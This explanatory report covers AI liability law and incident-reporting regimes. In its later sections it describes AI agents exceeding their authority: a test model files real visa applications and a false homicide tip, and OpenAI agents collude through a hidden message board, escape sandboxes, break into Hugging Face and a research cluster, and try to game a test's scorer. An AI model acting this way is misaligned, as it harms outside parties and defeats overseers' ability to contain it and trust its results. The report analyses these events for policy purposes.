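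Treating a chatbot's answer as speech doesn't guarantee that the company avoids liability either, because people can sue over some kinds of speech. ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money from a gun-rights group. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation, and a Georgia judge ruled for the company in May 2025. The journalist had seen warnings that ChatGPT could be wrong, and had disproved the story within about an hour and a half, according to the ABA Journal. The judge also found that Walters couldn't show fault or recover damages. The ruling applied ordinary defamation law to the facts and didn't give chatbots general immunity.

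A similar suit against Google is at an earlier stage. In July 2026 a Delaware judge refused to dismiss conservative activist Robby Starbuck's claim over false statements by Google's AI, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026).

Courts are increasingly reluctant to apply Section 230 as a defense for generative AI at the dismissal stage, according to Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026). Baran, Kim and Halberstadter explain that the ruling in *Bouck v. Meta*, a case about fraudulent advertisements, could make it easier to treat a platform as the creator of an ad that its AI tool generated. They stress that the judge was still assuming the plaintiffs' allegations were true.

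In April 2026 the highest court in Massachusetts also refused to let Section 230 block the state's suit against Meta. The state claims that Instagram's design induces compulsive use by children and that Meta misled the public about its safety. *With Opinions Like This, Congress Doesn’t Need to Repeal Section 230* criticizes the ruling, arguing that it severely limits, and perhaps eliminates, Section 230 immunity in Massachusetts.

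Some rulings in plaintiffs' favor don't settle whether a chatbot is a product. A federal judge in California let a suit over a killing proceed against OpenAI that same month, but Courthouse News reports that the dispute was over whether the case duplicated one in state court, so the judge didn't have to decide whether ChatGPT was a product.

### Iowa pleads deception

Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, under the state's Consumer Fraud Act. Seven other states filed similar suits the same day. Carolino (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia* that Bird accuses OpenAI of claiming ChatGPT is safe while the chatbot gives dangerous medical advice and encourages people to hurt themselves and others. Bernard and Hendrix add that the states object to OpenAI's age ratings for the app and its description of ChatGPT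 as trustworthy and reliable. Iowa's suit has a separate count about OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Suing over OpenAI's own claims about what it sells mostly avoids the product-or-speech dispute, because the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising. Section 230 shouldn't matter much either, because nobody else made those claims. To get an injunction over a false claim, Iowa generally doesn't have to prove that any particular person relied on it or suffered harm. It can therefore avoid having to show that a conversation caused a death, which is the hardest part of cases like Raine.

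On May 13, 2026, the same county court let Bird's suit against the gaming platform Roblox go forward, including her claims that the company had misled parents about its safety tools, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Celebrates Victory in Fight to Protect Iowa Children* (2026).

The drawback of deception cases is that a company can avoid them by promising less. If the pharmacy had never claimed that its chatbot was reliable, a deception case would be weak, but the chatbot would still give the wrong dose. Iowa partly addresses this in its petition by also accusing OpenAI of failing to provide proper warnings or restrictions (Opsahl, 2026, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*).

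Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in June on several grounds, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). If a judge rejects one, the others can continue. Texas sued them in October under its consumer protection laws, according to Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims*.

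### Is a claim about design really a claim about words?

Critics of the product label think plaintiffs are using the word "design" to get around the First Amendment. AEI argues that Garcia's suit was about whether a chatbot's words caused harm, however her lawyers framed it. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on selling violent video games to children because games are protected speech. It's hard to see why violent games would count as speech but a chatbot's conversation wouldn't.

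The objection becomes stronger when we consider what safer design the plaintiff wants. Making a chatbot safer often means changing what it says, whereas making a steering column safer means reshaping a piece of metal. A jury that finds the chatbot's design defective may in effect be deciding which sentences the company should have let it produce, and other developers will adjust their models to avoid the same verdict.

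The Free Speech Center's *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI* cites a count of nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers and predicts that broad liability would lead developers to restrict what their models can say. A company might, for example, make its chatbot refuse to discuss depression, even with an adult who has nobody else to talk to. In Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*, the law professor Eugene Volokh argues that emotional manipulation may not be a good way to distinguish these cases from older ones. Many novels and songs also try to manipulate people's feelings.

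Plaintiffs reply that many features, such as age checks, parental controls, or alerts to parents, can be judged without reading the conversation. A court reasoned similarly after Meta lost a social media addiction trial. Meta had relied on a 2024 Supreme Court decision protecting platforms' editorial judgments. The court responded that the decision didn't address harm from a platform's design features rather than its content, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal.

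This approach works well for age checks, but it makes causation harder to prove. Garcia would have had to show that her son died because nobody checked his age, even though the most disturbing evidence was what the chatbot wrote to him. The Raines' complaint about ignored warnings is somewhere in between, because a system can only flag a message about self-harm by reading it, but a rule that someone should respond to the flag needn't favor any opinion.

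A better reply in the wrong-dose case is that free speech has never protected every harmful sentence. A pharmacist who tells a parent to give 1,800 milligrams can't defeat a malpractice suit by calling the advice speech. But malpractice law depends on a professional's duty to a particular client, and it isn't clear that a chatbot or its developer has one. Without that duty, the father's case resembles the one against the mushroom guide's publisher, which had no duty to check the book. His best argument is that the pharmacy invited customers to ask for a dose for their own child, which no book does.

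### Europe counts software as a product

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, partly settles this question by defining software as a product, including AI systems that people use over the internet. It covers products that go on the market from December 9, 2026. The directive it replaces, from 1985, left the status of software unclear.

An injured person still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but they don't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider its foreseeable uses and any ability to keep learning after release.

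Proving a defect inside a language model could be nearly impossible for a family, so the directive lets courts presume one in several situations:

- The company refuses to disclose relevant evidence after a court orders it to.
- The product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred.
- The harm came from an obvious malfunction during normal use.
- Technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, and the claimant shows that a defect is at least likely.

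In the last situation, the court can also presume causation if that is what is hard to prove. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. The first is particularly important because many European courts offer much less discovery than American ones, so a family would otherwise have little chance of seeing the company's tests.

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to most private property, and the loss or corruption of data that isn't used for work. It doesn't cover discrimination, invasion of privacy or purely financial loss, so someone who lost money on a chatbot's tax advice would need to rely on another law. Free and open-source software is exempt if it is developed or supplied outside any commercial activity.

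Under the directive, a company's liability for a defective chatbot doesn't shrink when a third party helped cause the harm, so the father could sue without first finding out whether a stranger had planted the dose. He could also sue the model's developer as the maker of a defective component.

But the *Winter* problem remains, because the directive's introductory text excludes "information", such as the contents of media files and e-books, from the meaning of a product. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice held under the old directive that bad health advice didn't make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper's column had recommended putting grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours to relieve pain, when the writer meant minutes, and a reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction.

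A company could argue that the chatbot's wrong dose is like the newspaper's column. The father has a decent answer, since the chatbot's software produced the number and the directive plainly covers software, whereas the newspaper only printed what someone had written. European judges will probably accept this answer more readily than American ones, but they haven't had to rule on it yet.

### Bills in Congress

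The closest American equivalent is the AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products and create a federal right to sue their developers over defective designs and inadequate warnings. Individuals, state attorneys general and the US attorney general could bring cases. The bill hasn't become law. Kansas's attorney general, Kris Kobach, complained in October 2026 that the vast majority of the more than 150 AI bills in Congress hadn't even had a committee vote, and he gave this as a reason for the states to sue on their own.

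Passing the AI LEAD Act would end most of the argument over whether a chatbot is a product. A company could still argue that a verdict punished it for protected speech, because Congress can't take away First Amendment protection by changing a definition.

Other proposals would reduce developers' liability. Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would protect developers from some suits when professionals such as doctors use their systems, provided the developers publish certain information about how the systems work. The White House has recommended that states not hold developers liable for "third parties' unlawful use of their models", according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?*. Such a rule could help OpenAI in a case like the Florida State University shooting, but not in a suit by a parent whose child got the wrong dose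 because of a chatbot's answer to an ordinary question.

Both Senate bills will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Durbin is retiring, so Hawley would need a new partner to reintroduce the AI LEAD Act.

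## What must be reported under the new AI incident laws, and to whom?

California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have passed laws that require AI developers to report certain failures to the government within days. A lawsuit can also force a company to reveal what it knew about a failure, but often years later. None of these laws uses security, safety and content as its categories. Each has its own term for a failure that developers must report, but the definitions still reflect the older labels.

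### California's four kinds of incident

California's SB 53 became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. The law doesn't cover the pharmacy, but it may cover the firm that supplies its model.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) requires these developers to report a "critical safety incident", which can be any of four events:

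- Someone accesses, changes or copies a model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- Loss of control of a model causes death or bodily injury.
- A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such behavior.

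A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

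Stolen weights are a security matter, and product regulators have long looked for bodily injury. The deception category doesn't fit any of the older labels well, since it may involve no attacker, no injured person and no harmful text to remove.

SB 53's list of reportable incidents includes almost no content problems. Instructions for a weapon could count as contributing to a catastrophic risk, unless people can find substantially similar information elsewhere. Fake nudes and defamation aren't on the list. The law doesn't define "loss of control", so a lawyer could argue that the term covers a chatbot that encourages suicide against its developer's rules, but that argument would be weak because the law is about catastrophes.

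Lawmakers narrowed SB 53 before they passed it, so that some events must be reported only if somebody is hurt. This condition is odd for stolen weights, because a thief can keep the copy indefinitely and any injury might come years later, when nobody can trace it to the theft. SB 53's whistleblower protections still use a wider definition, which also covers thefts of weights that lead only to property damage. But that definition helps determine which employees the law protects and doesn't affect what the company has to report.

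An earlier version of the bill also sent reports to the attorney general and defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths, according to an early analysis by the California State Assembly. In the version described in a later Assembly analysis, reports go to the state's emergency managers and the threshold is 50 deaths.

The requirement of actual harm also limits when the law's fastest deadline applies. A developer has 24 hours to alert the police or another suitable authority if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. But three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require harm to have already happened. So the 24-hour rule probably doesn't apply when a developer discovers a danger that hasn't hurt anyone yet and the model hasn't deceived the developer.

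### Five duties compared

New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act list the same four events, in nearly the same words. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Governor Pritzker signed Illinois's law on July 6, according to Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026).

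The EU AI Act has two reporting duties, both for "serious incidents". Article 73 covers high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Article 55 sets no exact deadline, so a voluntary Code of Practice supplies several. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. xAI signed only its safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

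| | What triggers a report | Who receives it | Deadline | Confidentiality | Maximum penalty | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | A critical safety incident | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours, to a suitable authority, if life is in imminent danger | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million per violation | Yes |
| New York (RAISE Act) | The same four events | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred or learning facts that support a reasonable belief; the same 24-hour rule | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No; starts January 1, 2027 |
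| Illinois | The same four events | The state emergency management agency and the attorney general | 72 hours after learning facts that support a reasonable belief; the same 24-hour rule | Exempt from public-records requests | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | No; starts January 1, 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | The market-surveillance authority where the incident happened | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Authorities must protect confidential information | Set by each country | Not in practice; most high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
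| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice (largest models) | The same harms; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; under the code, 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other harms | Authorities must protect confidential information | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Yes, for models released since August 2025; older ones have until August 2027 |

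The EU postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, so Article 73 has little to apply to. In practice, only SB 53 and Article 55 currently bind developers.

When a reporting period starts matters as much as how long it lasts. California's 15 days start when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, and a company might take weeks to decide that it has one. Waymo had similar freedom with car recalls. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) removes most of this freedom by also starting the period when the developer learns enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred.

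None of these reports goes first to a CERT or a content regulator, and only the Article 73 report goes to a product-safety authority. New York chose its financial regulator, which already requires banks to report cybersecurity incidents within 72 hours, so both the deadline and the choice of office come from cybersecurity reporting.

In all three states, the fines for failing to report apply only to "large" frontier developers, which have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for ignoring it. A $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. New York originally planned fines of $10 million and then $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*. The New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) rules out private lawsuits over breaches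 of the act.

It is also unclear how much would happen after a report arrived. California's Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers and can pass them to other officials, but SB 53 doesn't let the office order a developer to repair a model. From January 2027, the office will publish yearly summaries that don't name companies. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Members of the public can also file reports in all three states, but officials don't have to review them.

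Article 73 is stricter about what happens after an incident. The company must investigate, and until it has told the authorities, it can't alter the system in a way that might affect a later evaluation of the causes. OpenAI replaced its flattering version of GPT-4o within days, which was good for users, but an investigator would have wanted the faulty version kept.

The EU's definition also covers more harms to individuals. A single death qualifies, and the code counts serious harm to mental health. The definition's reference to fundamental rights might also cover some content harms, such as fake nudes or a discriminatory hiring decision, but only if authorities agreed that the company had broken a law protecting those rights.

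### Visa forms that nobody asked for

In May and August 2026, Anthropic was testing a model on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there, according to Hoefer (2026) in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*.

Anthropic told the department on October 8. Officials said they hadn't processed any of the applications and that no department systems had been compromised (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). Anthropic published an account the next day without naming the systems involved. The model had used a public form much as an applicant would, so there was no break-in for a security team to investigate.

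Tests also produced a made-up homicide report that went to authorities in Philadelphia, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026). Such a false tip could send police to an innocent person's home, again without anyone breaching a computer system.

SB 53 wouldn't have required a report on the visa forms, because they injured nobody, caused no catastrophe and, as far as anyone has described, didn't involve deceiving Anthropic. They weren't a serious incident under the EU's definition either. Most people would still want a developer to notice when its model starts dealing with a government department on its own.

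### The AI as source, the system as target

On October 16, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA published guidance titled *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). It calls the visa type of failure an "SI control incident", where "SI" stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

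In a control incident, one or more AI agents take significant actions that nobody instructed them to take, and those actions compromise the policies, controls or security measures that the operator uses to limit the task or keep people in charge. These limits can be implicit, so the guidance would cover the visa filings even if nobody at Anthropic had written down that the model shouldn't apply for real visas.

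The agencies distinguish a control incident, in which an AI system is the source of the trouble, from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, for example if an agent breaks into another company's computers without being instructed to. But an agent that moves a robot arm, sends messages or spends money without permission can cause a control incident without targeting any information system.

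"Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an attacker directed the action. Under the guidance, an agent that obeys a prompt injection counts as instructed, so the injection isn't primarily a control incident. This keeps the old test of intent but applies it to whoever gave the instruction. A responder therefore has to know the cause before choosing the label, as in the case of the wrong dose.

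The distinction between source and target is useful but imprecise. The legal definition of a cybersecurity incident, which the guidance quotes, includes violations of law and of "acceptable use policies" as well as threats to systems and data. If the visa website's rules forbid automated submissions, the filings might qualify even though nobody broke into anything. Someone could also argue that 20 false applications damage the integrity of the department's records. Officials evidently didn't see the filings that way.

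The word "significant" is also vague. The agencies say incidents will vary in severity but leave severity scores for future work. A developer therefore has to judge whether one stray form is significant enough to report, or whether it would take twenty.

The guidance separately defines a near miss as an event that didn't become a control incident but carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of doing so. If the model had filled in the real visa form and a network filter had blocked the submission, that would have been a near miss.

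The guidance recommends that, after an incident, developers coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. All three recommendations are voluntary, but they cover more people than the state laws require developers to notify. SB 53, for example, doesn't require a developer to tell the affected company or the public.

The same failure can thus be reportable under one set of rules and invisible to another:

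| Failure | State laws | EU Code of Practice, for its signatories | Control incident under the federal guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A human thief copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | No | Yes, within 5 days | No; it is a cybersecurity incident |
| A child becomes seriously ill after a chatbot gives a wrong dose that nobody planted | No | Probably, within 15 days | Probably not; the chatbot was doing its assigned task, badly |
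| A teenager dies by suicide after a chatbot encourages it | Probably not | Probably, within 10 days | Probably not |
| An image generator makes fake nudes at users' request | No | Arguably, as a breach of fundamental-rights law | No; the users asked for them |
| A test model files visa applications on a live website | No | Probably not | Yes |

The code would require a report about the wrong dose only if the chatbot used one of the largest models and its developer found a reasonably likely link to the child's illness. The developer might never hear about the illness, because the parents would presumably complain to the pharmacy. Any report would go to officials in Brussels, and the code wouldn't require anyone to warn the father.

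### What the White House has asked for

CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* (2026) reports that President Trump set up the task force in early October 2026 after meeting the leaders of the largest AI companies. The task force took its first action on October 9 in response to the visa forms, telling AI companies that they must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm.

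*Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) describes this as a rare attempt by the administration to exert more power over AI developers. According to Aydogan's account of an Axios report, the task force called reporting a national security obligation, not a voluntary step, but its statement named no penalty or means of enforcement. A developer that ignored it might lose the administration's goodwill, which matters a lot to a company that wants government contracts, but that isn't the same as breaking a law.

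At its first formal meeting, on October 15, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defense official, in charge of designing a reporting system. The system is supposed to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. Jailbreaks happen so often that requiring an immediate report of each one would be unworkable, so Michael will have to decide which ones must be reported.

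Attendees didn't discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting. The task force has 120 days, ending in mid-February 2027, to settle the government's approach. Until then, developers have a federal demand to report everything at once, voluntary federal guidance, and a state law that covers very little.

On November 12, the task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026). These are ordinary cybersecurity incidents in which a person uses a new tool, AI, to attack somebody else's system. The target would report such an attack, whereas the developer had to report the visa case.

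### Should near misses count?

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization, wants reporting laws to cover much more. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in 2026, for example, California officials said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, though OpenAI notified EU authorities. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the public learned of recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, the companies that AI agents had breached, and government evaluators.

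This is good evidence that the laws miss important events, but weaker evidence about how much governments know, because a developer could have filed a confidential report that the public wouldn't normally hear about.

GovAI's first recommendation is to require reports of near misses. A system that collects reports only after a death can't help prevent that death. Aviation has collected earlier warnings since 1976, when NASA began running a confidential reporting system for pilots and others who notice something dangerous. The aviation regulator generally won't fine or suspend a pilot for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it to NASA within ten days, so a pilot who nearly lands on the wrong runway has a personal reason to report it.

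The second recommendation is to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. SB 53 partly does this already, because a critical safety incident can involve a model that the public has never used. Large developers must also send California regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these are a poor substitute for reports of actual incidents.

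It is hard for an outsider to get such an account. Rep. Casar, a Texas congressman, asked Anthropic how often in the past year its internal models had acted outside their authorized limits, and whether the company had told any government body. His office later complained in a letter that Anthropic's reply didn't address the question. A member of Congress can ask again in public, but the company generally doesn't have to answer unless a committee issues a subpoena.

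GovAI also wants independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU doesn't require these, and a developer that investigates itself may overlook its own management's mistakes. Investigators would need evidence, so GovAI recommends specifying what data developers must keep. Investigators would also need a reliable way to tell whose agent did something. For example, the State Department learned about the visa forms from Anthropic, about five months after the first one arrived. If the company hadn't told the department, it might have assumed that a careless applicant had abandoned them.

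The remaining two proposals are to test safe harbors for companies that report early and candidly, and to require developers to plan repairs. Under the second, someone would also check that developers make the repairs and that other developers learn from the incident, which would give reporting laws some of the benefits of a car recall.

### Too many reports, and who might read them

Near misses are hard to count because almost any strange behavior could foreseeably have become something worse. According to Casar's letter, Anthropic had reviewed 141,006 test runs while looking for incidents like the three it had disclosed. If one run in 1,000 contained a near miss, that review alone would have produced about 141 reports. Several large developers run such tests constantly, and an office set up to handle rare catastrophes could easily overlook an important report among hundreds of unimportant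 ones. Security teams already have this problem with duplicate and mistaken vulnerability reports.

*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing SB 53, lists how to triage incident information among the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. It says the state should ensure it gets enough information about serious incidents, a narrower goal than collecting every near miss.

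Duplicate filing is a smaller problem than it looks, at least within the United States, because the state forms require nearly the same few facts: the date, a short description, and the reasons the event qualifies. If somebody stole a model's weights in January 2027 and used them in a way that injured people, the developer would report to one office in California, one in New York and two in Illinois, as well as the EU's AI Office if it had signed the code. The White House would expect to hear immediately, and the ordinary cybersecurity rules might require still more reports.

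The states have also planned for a single federal report. All three let officials designate a federal law or guidance document with equivalent standards, which a developer can then follow instead. New York would still require a copy of the report. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* accepts a federal standard only if it also requires comparable independent audits. A developer that chooses this option violates state law if it breaks the designated federal standard, so even a voluntary federal document could become binding if it were strict enough for a state to designate it.

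Fear of liability is a more serious obstacle. A developer that reports a critical safety incident has to explain in writing why the event qualifies as one, and a plaintiff's lawyer would want that explanation. The state laws exempt these reports from public-records requests, but that alone doesn't stop a plaintiff from demanding one in discovery. A cautious company lawyer may therefore advise that an ambiguous event doesn't qualify.

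According to Eastland's *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure* (2026), White House task force officials recommended on November 12 that agencies ease liability to encourage disclosure. The risk is that a company could injure people, report the injuries promptly and then claim protection from the victims' lawsuits.

Transport law handles this better. Congress bars the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports as evidence in suits for damages, but injured people can still sue and prove the same facts another way. An AI law could protect incident reports the same way while leaving the developer's logs and tests available to courts.

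It would also help to treat near misses differently depending on whether they affected anyone outside the company. A developer could report quickly whenever a model's uninstructed action reached an outsider, as the visa forms did, and send a summary of purely internal near misses every three months. California already expects large developers to send their internal risk summaries on roughly that schedule, so the extra work should be manageable. New York might not need a new law, because Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026) lets the state's new AI office consider additional reporting requirements by regulation, including information about what a developer learned after an incident.

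## Who responded when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, without being told to. Unlike Anthropic's stray visa applications, this was clearly a break-in, but it also involved models acting against their developer's wishes, so several kinds of responder had a reason to step in.

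The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well models can exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran the test in virtual computers called sandboxes, which were supposed to keep the agents off the internet and apart from one another. It also switched off some of the safeguards it uses in its public products, because it wanted to measure the models' full abilities.

### A problem OpenAI thought it had fixed

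The trouble started in May, when agents in training discovered they could leave notes for one another on an internal server that supplied them with software. Some then found a way to reach the internet through that server. An OpenAI team noticed some of this activity late that month. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool raised an alert on June 27, and responders traced it to an ExploitGym test whose agents were leaving one another messages on the server. The staff on call advised that OpenAI didn't need to stop the test.

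On July 4, the agents' activity overloaded the server and it went down. OpenAI's responders investigated the next day and found that the agents had gained administrator control of it. The responders took the server offline, revoked the agents' credentials and blocked the route the agents had used. OpenAI privately reported the flaw to JFrog, which makes the server's software, on July 6 and restarted the tests on July 7.

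By July 8 the agents had a new message board and another way onto the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that the company hadn't yet understood the "broader containment and alignment implications" of what it had seen. (Alignment means, roughly, whether a model does what its developer intends.)

### Five days without a culprit

Between July 10 and 13, the agents got into Hugging Face's production systems by combining login credentials they found exposed online with previously unknown software flaws. They reached internal data and copied four private code repositories.

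Hugging Face detected the intrusion and announced it on July 16. The company wrote in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent system had carried out the attack from start to finish, but that it didn't know which model was behind the attack. It had already closed the flaws, rebuilt the affected machines and reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It also advised users to replace their access tokens, which work like passwords.

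OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on July 19. By then the agents had also attacked OpenAI's internal network, where they gained administrator access to a research cluster. OpenAI connected the activity to the Hugging Face break-in on July 20 and told the public on July 21. OpenAI (2026) filed the announcement under "Security" and called the event an "unprecedented cyber incident".

Accounts differ on who alerted whom. OpenAI wrote in that post that its security team had discovered the activity internally. Its later technical report adds that OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face about some exposed credentials and then worked out the connection. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, states that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face told it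 about the attack. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) cites Reuters' sources as saying that OpenAI noticed only after somebody had notified the FBI, which is consistent with OpenAI's own dates. On any of these accounts, Hugging Face detected the agents before OpenAI did.

### The security response

Hugging Face had more than 17,000 recorded events to analyze. It first tried commercial AI models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands. The filters assessed only the text, much as a content moderator might, and could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so they hindered the security team. The company switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model it could run on its own machines, and finished in hours what it thought would normally take days. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to a program that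 gives trusted security teams access to its models' hacking capabilities.

OpenAI brought in outside advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, to check its understanding of what the agents had done on both companies' networks. OpenAI privately reported the second flaw to the server software's maker, along with others its models had found during the review. It also found that the agents had used exposed credentials to enter four accounts on four other online services, and said it would notify the services' owners directly.

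Other security organizations spread the news. On July 21, Thailand's national response team, ThaiCERT, relayed Hugging Face's findings in a bulletin, *Hugging Face, Major Open-Source AI Platform, Hacked by Automated AI Agent* (2026). On July 27, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), a report for corporate security chiefs that hundreds of them had reviewed. With OpenAI's help, Hugging Face then published its own post-mortem, which Fortune (2026) reported was 23 pages long.

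All of this happened within two weeks of the first disclosure. The security route was fast because it already had people on call, firms for hire, and a custom of telling vendors about flaws. It was less useful for compensating Hugging Face. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defenses, and for the details of the hack so that others could study them, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Vulnerability disclosure has no procedure for requests like the one for computing power, so Delangue had to negotiate.

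### A review of the agents' behavior

Forensic work can establish which machines the agents entered, but it's less good at explaining why. OpenAI soon described the event in terms of safety too. In a July 24 statement, a spokesperson called it "an important moment for AI safety" (Fortune, 2026). On July 29 OpenAI agreed to let two outside groups study the agents' behavior: METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, which works on AI safety.

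Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on August 26. They found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already public. Many agents recognized that the attack was out of bounds but took part because they thought it would help the group cheat.

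Wijk and colleagues also concluded that the agents broke in mostly to learn how the test would be scored. OpenAI had first said they broke in to steal the test's answers. The agents gained nothing from the attack, because those on the board had already worked out how to produce answers that OpenAI's scorer would have accepted. They wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had got those answers.

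Many of the tasks were also impossible or nearly impossible. OpenAI's analysis found that none of its models had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident. This suggests giving agents an acceptable way to report that a task can't be done, a remedy that a security team would be unlikely to think of.

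The review had narrow limits, however. OpenAI set the period to be studied as the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, which left out both the message boards in May and the later takeover of OpenAI's own cluster. (The reviewers themselves spent six days at OpenAI's offices.) The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering matters such as which models took part, what instructions they had, how they reasoned and whether they hid what they were doing. They agreed to leave out:

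- how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked
- how far the security compromise went
- how the behavior arose in training
- whether it was part of a broader pattern
- how well OpenAI had investigated, and whether its planned fixes were adequate

The reviewers could therefore explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face, but not why OpenAI failed to stop them. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, told Mission Local that the reviewers had done a good job but had hardly touched on "OpenAI's organizational failures".

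OpenAI could also redact almost anything that wasn't public. The reviewers wrote that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment, and OpenAI twice invited them back after an initial two days, which suggests it wasn't trying to rush them. They had far too many transcripts to read, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. That model had taken part in the attack, and the reviewers couldn't rule out that it had misled them about the attack.

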